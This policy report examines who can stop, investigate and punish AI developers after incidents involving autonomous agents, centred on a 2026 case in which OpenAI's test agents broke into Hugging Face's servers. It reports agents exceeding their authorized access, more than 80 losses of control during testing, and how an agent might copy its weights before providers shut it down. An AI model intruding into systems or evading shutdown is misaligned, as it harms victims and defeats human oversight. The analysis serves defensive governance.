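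Some Europeans wanted a faster reaction. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, calling Europe's response to the July break-in "silent". The criticism is a little unfair, because the Commission couldn't compel answers until 2 August, and sending requests to 30 companies within four weeks is quick for a regulator. But by then OpenAI's agents had been switched off for almost a month, so the requests could help prevent another incident but not manage this one.

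### The EU's cyber crisis plan

If an AI agent attacked computers in several EU countries, cyber specialists would probably do more of the coordinating than AI regulators. Every member state has at least one computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, which receives reports of attacks and helps victims. These teams share technical findings through a network established by EU law. A second network, EU-CyCLONe, links the officials who manage cyber crises in each country. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports both networks.

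The EU's cyber crisis plan, the Cyber Blueprint, describes how these groups should work together. Member states adopted the current version in June 2025. CSIRTs deal with the technical problem, while EU-CyCLONe assesses the wider effects and prepares options for political leaders. Ministers make the political decisions, and the country holding the EU Council's rotating presidency can activate the EU's general crisis arrangements.

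The plan is only a recommendation and has no overall commander. Each country stays in charge of its own response, partly because the EU treaties leave national security to member states. The plan also doesn't let cyber officials give orders to an AI developer. If a CSIRT traced an attack to a developer's test, it would need the developer or the AI Office to explain the model's behaviour. ENISA could help connect CSIRTs with the AI Office and developers, since it already supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. According to Agence Europe, Anthropic has also offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

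### Britain's lead department

Britain has a simpler system, in which one "lead government department" plans for each kind of emergency and takes charge of the national response. The health department leads in a pandemic, for example, and the environment department leads in a flood. If it isn't clear who should lead, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work between departments, decides. In a serious emergency, ministers and officials meet in the Cabinet Office's briefing rooms, known as COBR, and in the worst cases the prime minister takes overall charge.

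This comes closer to a lead authority than anything in the EU or the United States, but it works best for emergencies that the government has already identified. Departments are responsible for the acute risks in the national risk assessment, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that the assessment instead treats AI as a "chronic driver", a long-term trend. The assessment looks only two years ahead and excludes events it considers less likely than once in 100,000 years. An AI incident would therefore probably be treated as something else, such as a cyberattack or a failure in hospitals, each of which could have a different lead.

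A named lead can still prepare for the wrong emergency. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues also describe a more flexible approach, in which the government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026 and, for the first time, had critics look for weaknesses in that assessment. Skills such as emergency communication would be useful whichever department led.

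The Cabinet Office, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute are the British bodies most likely to be involved, but none of them has a general statutory power to make an AI developer stop running a model. The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, can offer advice and technical help. The AI Security Institute, part of the technology department, needs developers' cooperation to test their models. Regulators have statutory powers, but only within their own fields. For example, the data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data.

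Ministers have a much broader power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to health services or the supply of money. The regulations can prohibit activities and require people to follow directions, so Britain might be able to order a shutdown on its own territory. But ministers would have to conclude that the need was urgent and that existing laws might not be enough, and they chose not to use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The power is therefore an uncertain substitute for the specific powers that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found missing in 2025.

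### The German bank and the British hospitals

In the test scenario, the German bank's report would go to BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor. EU rules require supervisors to share details of major incidents with other authorities, so the BSI, Germany's cyber agency, would probably hear about it soon. BaFin could direct the bank's response, and the BSI could help the bank find the agent and block it. Neither could simply order the Californian developer to shut the agent down.

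The EU's AI Office might have some power over the developer if the developer sold the model in Europe. The office could demand information and perhaps impose an interim measure, but stopping sales wouldn't stop the copies the developer was running itself. Some of those copies would be on servers in Ireland, where German officials would need Irish help.

The EU's cyber crisis plan might not apply to the test scenario. EU law calls a cyber incident large-scale if it overwhelms one member state or has a significant impact on at least two. Germany is the only member state with victims in the scenario, because Britain has left the EU and Ireland only hosts the servers. Unless the disruption overwhelmed Germany or spread to customers in, say, Austria, the incident might not qualify as large-scale. German and Irish specialists could still talk through the CSIRT network, but Germany would run its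 own response.

In Britain, the Department of Health and Social Care would probably lead, with technical help from the NCSC. In May 2017 WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world, disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England. The National Audit Office found that it wasn't immediately clear who should lead the response, because the NHS had never rehearsed for a national cyberattack. The NHS and the NCSC have had years to improve since then, but an AI incident could involve a company trying to help stop its own system, which WannaCry did not.

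A British official would also have to speak to that company. The AI Security Institute is likely to know the right people there, while the health department would be responsible for the patients. COBR could bring the two together once officials realised that the broken booking system involved an AI agent. Officials might take longer to learn about the bank in Frankfurt. Britain is no longer a member of the EU's cyber networks, so the NCSC and the BSI would have to share information directly. Emergency regulations could help British hospitals disconnect their systems, but the servers running the agent are all outside Britain.

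### China's national emergency plan

China's leaders issued a new National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025 to replace one from 2005. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the plan lists AI security incidents with earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security among the dangers that need "mass monitoring and prevention". The Strategist, an Australian policy site, calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level.

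Monitoring is only the first step in a response, and AI's inclusion on this list doesn't determine who would order a model's shutdown. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, treats the list as a sign that AI is becoming part of emergency planning. It adds that more detailed measures for the most advanced AI "remain to be seen".

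China's general emergency system is well established. The law divides a response into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery, and officials have used this structure for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. A 2017 national plan makes the Cyberspace Administration of China the coordinator for cyber incidents, while the police and other ministries keep their own responsibilities. The response to an attack by a rogue AI agent would probably follow that plan. It's less clear who would lead if an AI system caused harm in some other way.

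In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee, TC260, published emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the guidelines set four levels of severity, from general incidents to especially major ones, such as AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Under the guidelines, companies should form response teams, hold drills, prepare to suspend a service and report significant incidents to regulators. Zhang and colleagues say the guidelines also cover AI-generated cyberattacks, but Concordia AI found only brief references to such attacks and none to loss of control.

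Concordia AI still considers the guidelines useful, because companies could later apply the same procedures to worse incidents. Zhang and colleagues are also fairly optimistic, though they call China's measures for reducing catastrophic AI risks in advance "underdeveloped". They want regulators to require developers to test models for dangerous abilities and to write plans for what they will do if a model has them. Regulators could add both requirements to the existing checks companies must pass before offering an AI service to the public.

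This proposal would do more to prevent an incident than to organise the response. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing their work to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

A smaller case from early 2026 suggests how Chinese authorities work together. An AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies because of data security concerns. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data, and the industry ministry's vulnerability database published its own warning. A state-backed industry alliance then issued security advice. These bodies apparently acted without conflict, but they were limiting the use of a product and did not have to stop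 an agent that was already out of control.

China's leaders seem to think there is more to do. At a forum in 2026, President Xi Jinping again called for "early warning and emergency response systems" for AI, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American AI safety organisation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a senior legal scholar wants the central government to have authority to pause AI systems that pose existential risks. This suggests the scholar sees no clear legal basis for such an order today, although regulators already have considerable control over which AI services reach the Chinese public.

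### How 24 countries compare

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, compared how ready 24 countries were to deal with risks from advanced AI. About 40 per cent, or roughly ten, had "relatively stable arrangements" for responding to incidents and coordinating between agencies. About two-thirds had such arrangements for monitoring risks, so more countries seem ready to notice a problem than to manage one. Fewer than 30 per cent had them for warning other countries and holding joint exercises.

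The rating for emergency coordination rests on six yes-or-no questions. Does the country have:

- emergency plans that cover AI
- rules for coordination between agencies
- exercises that involve AI
- a record of responding to real incidents
- reviews after incidents
- official notices of systems restored and faults corrected?

The researchers used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers, the top two of which count as stable arrangements. They published no overall scores or rankings.

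The research used public information, so a secret plan would count as no plan, and it includes the caveat that finding no evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove that a country lacks one. This could matter a great deal, because governments often keep emergency plans confidential. A public plan may also work less well in an emergency than it appears to on paper, though the questions about exercises and real incidents partly allow for that.

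The comparison generally counts only rules and channels that specifically mention AI, and excludes general cybersecurity rules. Britain's lead-department system and the EU's cyber crisis plan might therefore get little or no credit, even though officials would probably rely on them in an AI incident. The comparison covers countries rather than the EU as a whole, but it counts directly applicable EU law for France, Germany and Italy.

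The 24 countries are not a representative sample either. Thirteen are high-income, and the researchers chose them all partly by how much public information was available. The report comes from a programme of the World Internet Conference, and its writing group works mainly at Chinese institutions, although one of its three leaders is at the University of Cambridge. The evidence ends on 31 August 2026, so it omits later steps such as the American guidance on rogue agents published in October.

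## Who can make cloud and compute providers shut an AI system down?

A compute provider can cut a customer off within minutes, so it is the obvious company to call when a developer can't stop its own AI system. Governments have few ways to force a provider to act, because legislators wrote the relevant laws for criminals, hostile states and failing suppliers to banks. In most emergencies, a provider would probably act at the developer's request or under its contract with the developer.

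### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses privacy policies, other public documents and interviews to work out what providers can see.

| Information | Can the provider see it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Machines rented, and for how long | Yes, for billing | Hardly ever |
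| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers collect this | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and the model itself | Not normally | No need to |

A provider can often tell from the technical records what kind of job a customer is running. Training a frontier model, for example, keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate with little internet traffic. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software distinguished AI jobs of ten different designs with 95 per cent accuracy. But researchers ran most of the jobs in such studies themselves, so the jobs were probably more uniform than those of real customers. Even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

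An agent breaking into a bank would be harder to spot than a training run. The agent uses an existing model, may need only a few machines, and constantly exchanges data with the internet, as any online shop does.

Encryption further limits what cloud providers can see. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys, according to the law journal article *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025). They also offer "confidential computing", which processes data inside hardware that the provider's staff can't look into. AI developers have good reason to want this, because it protects model weights from theft. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked it fourth among the most important measures for the field. But it would also make it harder for a provider to confirm that a customer's agent had gone wrong. Heim and colleagues hope the same hardware could let a customer prove particular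 facts about a model, such as its result on a safety test, without revealing anything else. Nobody has fully tested this in commercial use.

### What a provider can do under its contract

Heim and colleagues rate suspending an account as highly feasible, and providers do it routinely. A provider can't currently stop one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If a developer used the same account to run a rogue agent and chatbots for its own customers, the provider would have to switch off both or rely on the developer to identify the agent's servers.

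Amazon's standard customer agreement allows the company to suspend an account immediately if the customer's use threatens the security of Amazon's service or of anyone else. The largest AI developers negotiate their own contracts and seldom publish them, so outsiders don't know whether those contracts include the same term.

A provider can also cut a server's network connection and leave the machine running. The agent then can't reach its targets, and investigators can still examine the server's memory. The provider can copy the disks and save the logs before anyone wipes the machine. A US government agency can require a provider to keep existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while the agency applies for a court order.

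In August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it didn't look at the customer's content. It checked its own business records, found support for parts of the report and disabled some of the unit's services about seven weeks after the report was published. A provider could act much faster against a customer whose servers were attacking a hospital, but it would still start with only its own records.

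### The case for using providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues want governments to give providers a formal role in regulating AI. Providers would protect the models on their servers, keep records on customers who use very large amounts of computing power, verify what those customers tell regulators, and enforce the rules by restricting access.

Governments already use private companies to help enforce rules. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks keep records and help stop illegal payments. Computing power may be easier to supervise than money, since far fewer companies can host a frontier model than can open a bank account.

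Before providers could enforce anything, governments would have to set rules on when a developer may use large amounts of computing power. They would also need a formal channel to the providers and a clear division of authority between officials and companies. Heim and colleagues offer their proposal as a basis for debate and leave most of the international legal questions to others.

Some providers have a financial stake in the developers they would police. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues worry that such partners could collude on false reports, so they suggest outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licences for the providers themselves. These ties could help in an emergency, because staff at the provider and the developer already know each other, but the provider could also be reluctant to damage its own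 investment.

Lu raises a constitutional objection to the monitoring. If the American government made a provider inspect customers' data when the provider had no reason of its own to do so, a court might treat the inspection as a government search. An order to build a tool for decrypting that data might also violate the provider's freedom of speech. Lu is much less concerned about reporting objective figures, such as how much processing power a customer used. The objection is also weaker against an emergency shutdown, because a provider can suspend an account without inspecting the customer's data.

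### What happened to customer verification

The United States came close to making providers keep such records. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed that providers verify the identity of their AI customers, much as banks do. President Biden's executive order on AI adopted part of this idea in October 2023. In January 2024, the Commerce Department issued a draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

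The draft required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the company would have to give the department the customer's name, contact details, means of payment and internet addresses. The department could also impose "special measures", making a provider restrict or close accounts, but only against foreign users or countries with a record of using American cloud services for malicious purposes.

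The rule apparently never took effect. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting training runs. The identity checks were based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, but the department doesn't seem to have finished them either. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The rule would have made little difference in the test scenario, because the customer is Californian. Heim and colleagues had wanted to extend the checks to American developers.

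Washington has since concentrated on Chinese companies that rent American chips they can't legally import. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explained in July that renting out a chip remotely generally didn't count as exporting it under the export rules. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to chips, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate hadn't voted by late July. Another bill, which the news agency IANS described in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily.

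The Commerce Department acted in November without waiting for the Senate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule should keep companies from getting around export restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule controls the chips rather than their rental. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. This gives the department a say over who rents American chips, even abroad, but no obvious way to stop an agent that belongs to a Californian developer.

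### Powers that could compel a shutdown

| Power | Who may use it | Against whom | Does it reach servers abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US court injunction | Government agencies, or victims with a legal claim | The developer, and sometimes its providers | Often, if an American company controls them |
| US search warrant | Investigators, with a judge's approval | Anyone holding evidence | For data that American providers hold, but not for seizing machines |
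| US emergency economic powers | The president, usually through the Treasury or Commerce Department | Foreign people, companies and governments | Yes, if an American company runs them |
| EU supervision of critical suppliers | European financial supervisors | Technology suppliers that they designate | For inspections, with the supplier's consent and no objection from the host country |
| UK supervision of critical suppliers | The Bank of England and financial regulators | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | It can cover foreign suppliers, but enforcement abroad is difficult |

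In a similar case in 2011, a US federal court let the Justice Department replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, a malicious program on a very large number of computers. The department then sent infected machines in the United States a command to stop running it. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm.

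A cloud company that has only rented out computers may argue that it isn't a party to the dispute. The All Writs Act of 1789 sometimes lets US courts order outsiders to help. Apple fought such an order in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, and the FBI dropped the case before a higher court ruled. A cloud company would probably be more willing to help than Apple was if an AI agent were attacking hospitals.

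A court can order an American company to act on servers it controls in Ireland, though the order may conflict with Irish or EU law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 makes American providers hand over data they store abroad, but it doesn't cover shutting down software.

The emergency economic powers law behind many American sanctions lets the president forbid American companies to serve particular foreigners. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. This could work quickly against a rogue agent from a foreign developer, but is poorly suited to one from a Californian developer. The Communications Act also lets the president close communications facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, but it's unclear whether a data centre would qualify.

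Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU supervises cloud companies that banks depend on. In November 2025, the European supervisors designated 19 suppliers as critical, including the European arms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A lead supervisor can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier won't cooperate with an inquiry, the supervisor can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. But it can't order the supplier to shut down a customer. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using the supplier. In the test scenario, this would cut the German bank off from its own cloud company and leave the agent running.

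British regulators have a stronger power under rules that took effect in January 2025, which let them direct a designated supplier to do something or refrain from doing it. But this power is meant to protect services to financial firms, and the British victims in the test scenario are hospitals. A broader cybersecurity bill that the government introduced in November 2025 included a power for ministers to direct data centre operators and other important suppliers when national security is at risk. That power would suit the scenario better, but the agent's servers are all outside Britain.

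The AI Office's power to withdraw a model is directed at the developer, not at the companies that rent out the servers.

### When one provider doesn't act

Suppose the developer in the test scenario had also rented servers from a third company, which refused to stop the agent or didn't answer the phone. The agent could keep running there after the other two companies had acted. The chance of a complete shutdown falls with every company added. If, for illustration, each company had a 90 per cent chance of acting within an hour, independently of the others, all three would do so about 73 per cent of the time, and ten companies would all do so about 35 per cent of the time. A single court order might, however, reach several companies at once.

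An hour may also be too long. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. An agent with access to its own weights could send a copy elsewhere before the last company acted.

Running the copy is harder than making it, because the agent would have to rent or hijack enough powerful chips, and someone may notice the bill. So shutting the agent down at two companies out of three could still reduce the number of copies that can run at once. If the model stays in one place and only uses outside machines as a base, as seems to have happened in the July 2026 incident, stopping the model stops the agents. Even then, OpenAI took nine days to shut down every version on its own systems.

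In October 2020, Microsoft tried to disrupt Trickbot, a criminal network of infected computers. A federal court in Virginia let it disable the network's American servers, and it worked with internet companies abroad to remove others. Microsoft soon reported that it had eliminated 94 per cent of the network's main servers, including replacements the criminals had set up. But Trickbot recovered and was still active the following year.

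Providers could agree in advance how to warn each other. *AI Security Priorities* ranks coordinated plans for AI security incidents third among its most cost-effective measures, and says they should account for the many companies in AI supply chains. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share limited information to catch customers who split one training run among several companies. Providers could use the same channel to send urgent requests to look for an AI agent.

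A broader shutdown can also harm other customers. Many customers share a cloud company's servers, and an agent with stolen credentials may be running inside an innocent customer's account. Suspending that account stops the customer's business too. Closing an entire cloud region would affect far more customers. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world, including Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority. An official who closed the same region to stop the agent in the test scenario could do more damage to banks and hospitals than the agent had.

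### Matching the shutdown to the danger

Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of containment for a loss of control. The measures also depend on whether the AI is deliberately resisting people or the loss of control is accidental, as when several AI systems react to each other too quickly for anyone to intervene.

| Class | If the AI is resisting control | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
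| 0: no more than one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, compulsory human checks |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Cutting off computing power and parts of the network, with help from other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Turning off power and industrial production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

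The measures for accidents work like circuit breakers. Engineers install them in advance, they trip automatically, and people can reset them quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices fall too fast. If a breaker fails, Gruetzemacher wants it to leave the AI disconnected. Measures against a hostile AI would become more severe in steps, with increasingly senior officials approving each step.

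Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 to disrupt medicine, food and water for perhaps billions of people, and would reserve it for cases in which humanity was about to lose control of its future. Automatic breakers would rarely be suitable at this level because a false alarm would do so much harm.

The framework is a conceptual proposal, and no experiment or exercise supports it. It doesn't address how officials would detect or confirm a loss of control, or the international politics. Class 1 works only if the authorities can reach the computers the AI depends on, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a sophisticated AI might have spread to consumer devices the authorities can't easily target.

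The test scenario doesn't fit any class well. The agent runs in three countries, so it goes beyond Class 0, which covers a single data centre. But closing whole cloud regions under Class 1 would be excessive if suspending a few accounts would be enough. Gruetzemacher thinks incidents that affect only two or three data centres are unlikely and expects a big jump from one data centre to much wider restrictions.

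A simpler first step would be for the developer, as the customer, to ask both cloud companies to close its accounts in Virginia, Ireland and Singapore. Neither company would need a government order to agree, but each would have to make sure that the request came from the developer and not from someone with a stolen password. Any copies of the system in other customers' accounts would keep running, and the cloud companies would have to find those accounts and decide whether to cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

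## Who can investigate and punish a company afterwards?

Several American authorities are investigating OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and California has sued the company. None of these authorities has a duty to establish what happened and publish its findings. Most rely on consumer protection law, which they can use against companies that mislead the public. Criminal charges look unlikely because nobody seems to have intended the break-in. People abroad who were hurt by a similar incident could sue, but they might find it hard to collect any money.

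### The American inquiries

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, November 2026) lists the main inquiries as those by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a coalition of states and four individual state attorneys general.

| Investigator | Legal basis | What it can compel | Position in early December 2026 |
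|---|---|---|---|
| Senate subcommittee on disaster management | Congress's power to gather information for lawmaking | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Asked OpenAI for records by 1 October |
| FTC | Ban on unfair or deceptive business practices | Documents and testimony, through a court if a company refuses | Gathering evidence |
| California attorney general | Unfair competition and public nuisance law | Documents and testimony | Suing OpenAI |
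| Alabama attorney general | Probably state consumer protection law | Documents and testimony | Issued a subpoena on 24 August |
| Montana attorney general | Probably state consumer protection law | Documents and testimony | Opened an investigation |
| Florida attorney general | Consumer protection, negligence, strict liability, fraud and nuisance law | Evidence, through its lawsuit | Suing since June, originally over ChatGPT |
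| Coalition of 15 states | Each member's own laws | Nothing as a group | Sent OpenAI a letter in August |

Governments can't use AI laws to demand information about anything short of a catastrophe, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Governments have to use powers from other laws or sue instead, so the table leaves out AI laws.

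The FTC confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). On 14 October it sent both companies civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the FTC is seeking documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, and plans to make senior executives testify. The marketing materials matter because a company that promised careful testing and didn't do it may have deceived its customers. But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive act. It normally obtains an order forbidding the practice and can seek fines if the company breaks the order.

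Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force. According to Curi, the task force announced in October that AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents. Ferguson should therefore be well informed about them, but he is also part of the administration's effort to keep American AI companies ahead.

The Senate inquiry is the only one in the table whose main purpose is to inform lawmakers. In September its chairman, Josh Hawley, asked OpenAI for internal communications, technical information and the reasoning behind its leaders' decisions. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he also complained that METR and Redwood Research had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed. OpenAI answered that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. The subcommittee can hold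 hearings and publish what it learns, but it can't fine anyone. House Democrats have promised their own investigations from January.

The state inquiries are easy to confuse. Alabama was one of the 15 states that wrote to OpenAI about the break-in, and issued its subpoena later the same month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026). *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reported that a coalition of 42 states had already subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June, a month before the break-in. In October another group of attorneys general sued over the safety of OpenAI's chatbot, particularly for children.

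Florida's lawsuit also began before the break-in. It targets ChatGPT, names chief executive Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues count it among the inquiries into the incident because of a later request for a temporary injunction.

In Europe, the closest known equivalent is the European Commission's round of information requests in August, which may not have included OpenAI.

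### California's lawsuit

California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigation, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

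The subpoena seems to have produced new information. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the 80 may have been minor, but METR and Redwood Research's inquiry was too narrow to produce such a figure.

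California is asking a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and return any money it gained improperly. It also wants the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to pay $2,500 each per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, they would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a court could count differently. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted misleading marketing messages individually, and Johnson & Johnson's penalty came to about $302 million.

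The nuisance claim is less conventional. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community shares, such as the use of a road. California cities and counties have applied the idea more broadly before, including against makers of lead paint, which settled for $305 million in 2019. Bonta would have to persuade a court that unsafe AI testing is a similar danger to the public. If he succeeded, the court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, but the order wouldn't bind other developers.

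### Why hacking law fits badly

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1986 and punishes people who intentionally get into computers without authorization. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Some of the Act's offences cover reckless or accidental damage, but the access must still be intentional.

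No one at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, and a prosecutor can't charge the agents. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarizes a recent federal appeals ruling as holding that an AI agent can't violate hacking law, but the person behind it might.

Prosecutors can normally charge a company with a crime that an employee committed for its benefit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession included. Ohm meant that the conduct was serious, but in a criminal case prosecutors would have no employee's intent to attribute to the company, because no employee did these things.

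Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department unit that advises on computer crime, told Johnson in October that he wouldn't consider a charge under the law as it stands. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a prosecution would succeed. He explains in UW Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain" of the crime and going ahead anyway.

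Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argues that the first company whose agents broke into another organisation could say it didn't know this was possible, but that after several such cases no company can. This is a good argument that the next company will have been careless. It is weaker under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which requires intent, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers isn't the same as intending them to break into a particular one.

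No criminal charges had been filed by 13 October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Act to "AI agent operators". Sokhansanj also thinks Congress may need to act (*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, 2026). Bailey isn't sure an amendment would help, since hacking laws are supposed to apply to any technology. Congress would also have to decide how much fault a conviction should require. If it required none, a small business could be guilty of a crime because an AI assistant it had bought logged in to the wrong server.

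As the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes, hacking victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they have to prove the same intent. Intent is easier to prove when a company deliberately sends an agent to a site. In March 2026, a federal court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to help Amazon customers shop, according to Wu (2026). Perplexity had built the agent to visit sites like Amazon's, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue OpenAI.

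European criminal law has much the same problem. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which Germany, the UK and the United States have all joined, requires states to criminalise intentional unauthorised access. German prosecutors might find intent slightly easier to prove, because German law also treats people as acting intentionally if they foresee a result and accept it. They would still need evidence that someone at the company had accepted the risk of a break-in.

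### Whether "rogue" is an excuse

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue". They argue that a model's actions result from human decisions, and that investigators who start with the model's behaviour may end up helping the company defend itself. A report they published with Princeton University instead uses the term "AI model hazards" to mean ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held responsible.

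They cite the 64 days between the first warning on 26 May and the last shutdown on 29 July, when OpenAI's staff twice let cybersecurity tests go ahead despite clear signs of trouble.

Calling an AI agent "rogue" could affect the outcome of a lawsuit because it makes the harm sound unforeseeable. A victim who sues for negligence usually has to show that the company failed to prevent harm it could have foreseen, as lawyers explain in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, makes a comparison with someone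 who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage and is responsible for what it does, even without wanting it to hurt anyone.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told a House hearing on 2 December that people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the tests. Chilson wants regulators to use existing laws, which can require companies to take reasonable care when making such choices. Representative Eric Burlison said new rules could take two or three years to write and be out of date when they arrived. That worry is fair, though lawsuits can also take two or three years.

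Other witnesses and lawmakers wanted new rules because a lawsuit comes only after the harm. The SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress outlined in November, would require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks or face civil penalties. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, asked for compulsory testing, incident reports and access for independent evaluators. People can support such rules without accepting "rogue" as an excuse. Representative Maxwell Frost, who supports tighter rules, said companies can't call their models too strong to control while leaving gaps in their own systems.

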